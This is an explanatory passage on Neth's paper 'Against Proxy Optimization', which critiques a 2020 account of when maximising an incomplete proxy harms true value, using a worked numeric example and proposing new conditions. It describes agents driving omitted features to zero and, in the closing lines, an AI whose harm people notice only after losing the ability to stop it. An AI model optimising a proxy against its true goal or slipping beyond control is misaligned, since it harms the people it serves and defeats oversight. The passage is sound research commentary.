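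In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that maximising a fixed proxy tends to be harmful in the long run, but rejects a well-known account of when this happens.

That account comes from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who in 2020 described the world as a list of features, all valuable. The proxy includes only some of these features, and resources are limited. An agent can always raise the proxy by taking resources from an omitted feature, so it eventually pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that, under a mathematical condition called compactness, the true value then falls below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

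Neth objects that this last proviso may not hold. Suppose true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit the agent to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Maximising x drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25. If the agent started with x = 3 and y = 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with x = 2 and y = 2, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The agent misses the best possible value, about 6.64, in both cases, but it does worse than if it had done nothing only in the first. Neth also points out that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

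Neth proposes two replacement conditions. If the best outcome needs at least some of a feature the proxy omits, maximising the proxy will miss that outcome. If losing one such feature entirely would always leave things worse than they are now, maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than leaving them alone would.

Rewarding an imperfect measure can fall short of the best outcome without doing harm. In the theorem-proving experiment, rewarding the proposer only for difficulty worked less well than adding a judge, but better than having no proposer.

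These results concern the long run, and Neth concedes that they don't show how soon a proxy will fail. The paper's most practical suggestion is to optimise until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires a way to tell whether the goal is getting closer. Designers of a mathematics solver can test it on new problems, though someone still has to choose problems that matter. No comparable test exists for an AI meant to benefit humanity by satisfying its curiosity, and people might notice the harm only after they had lost the ability to stop it.
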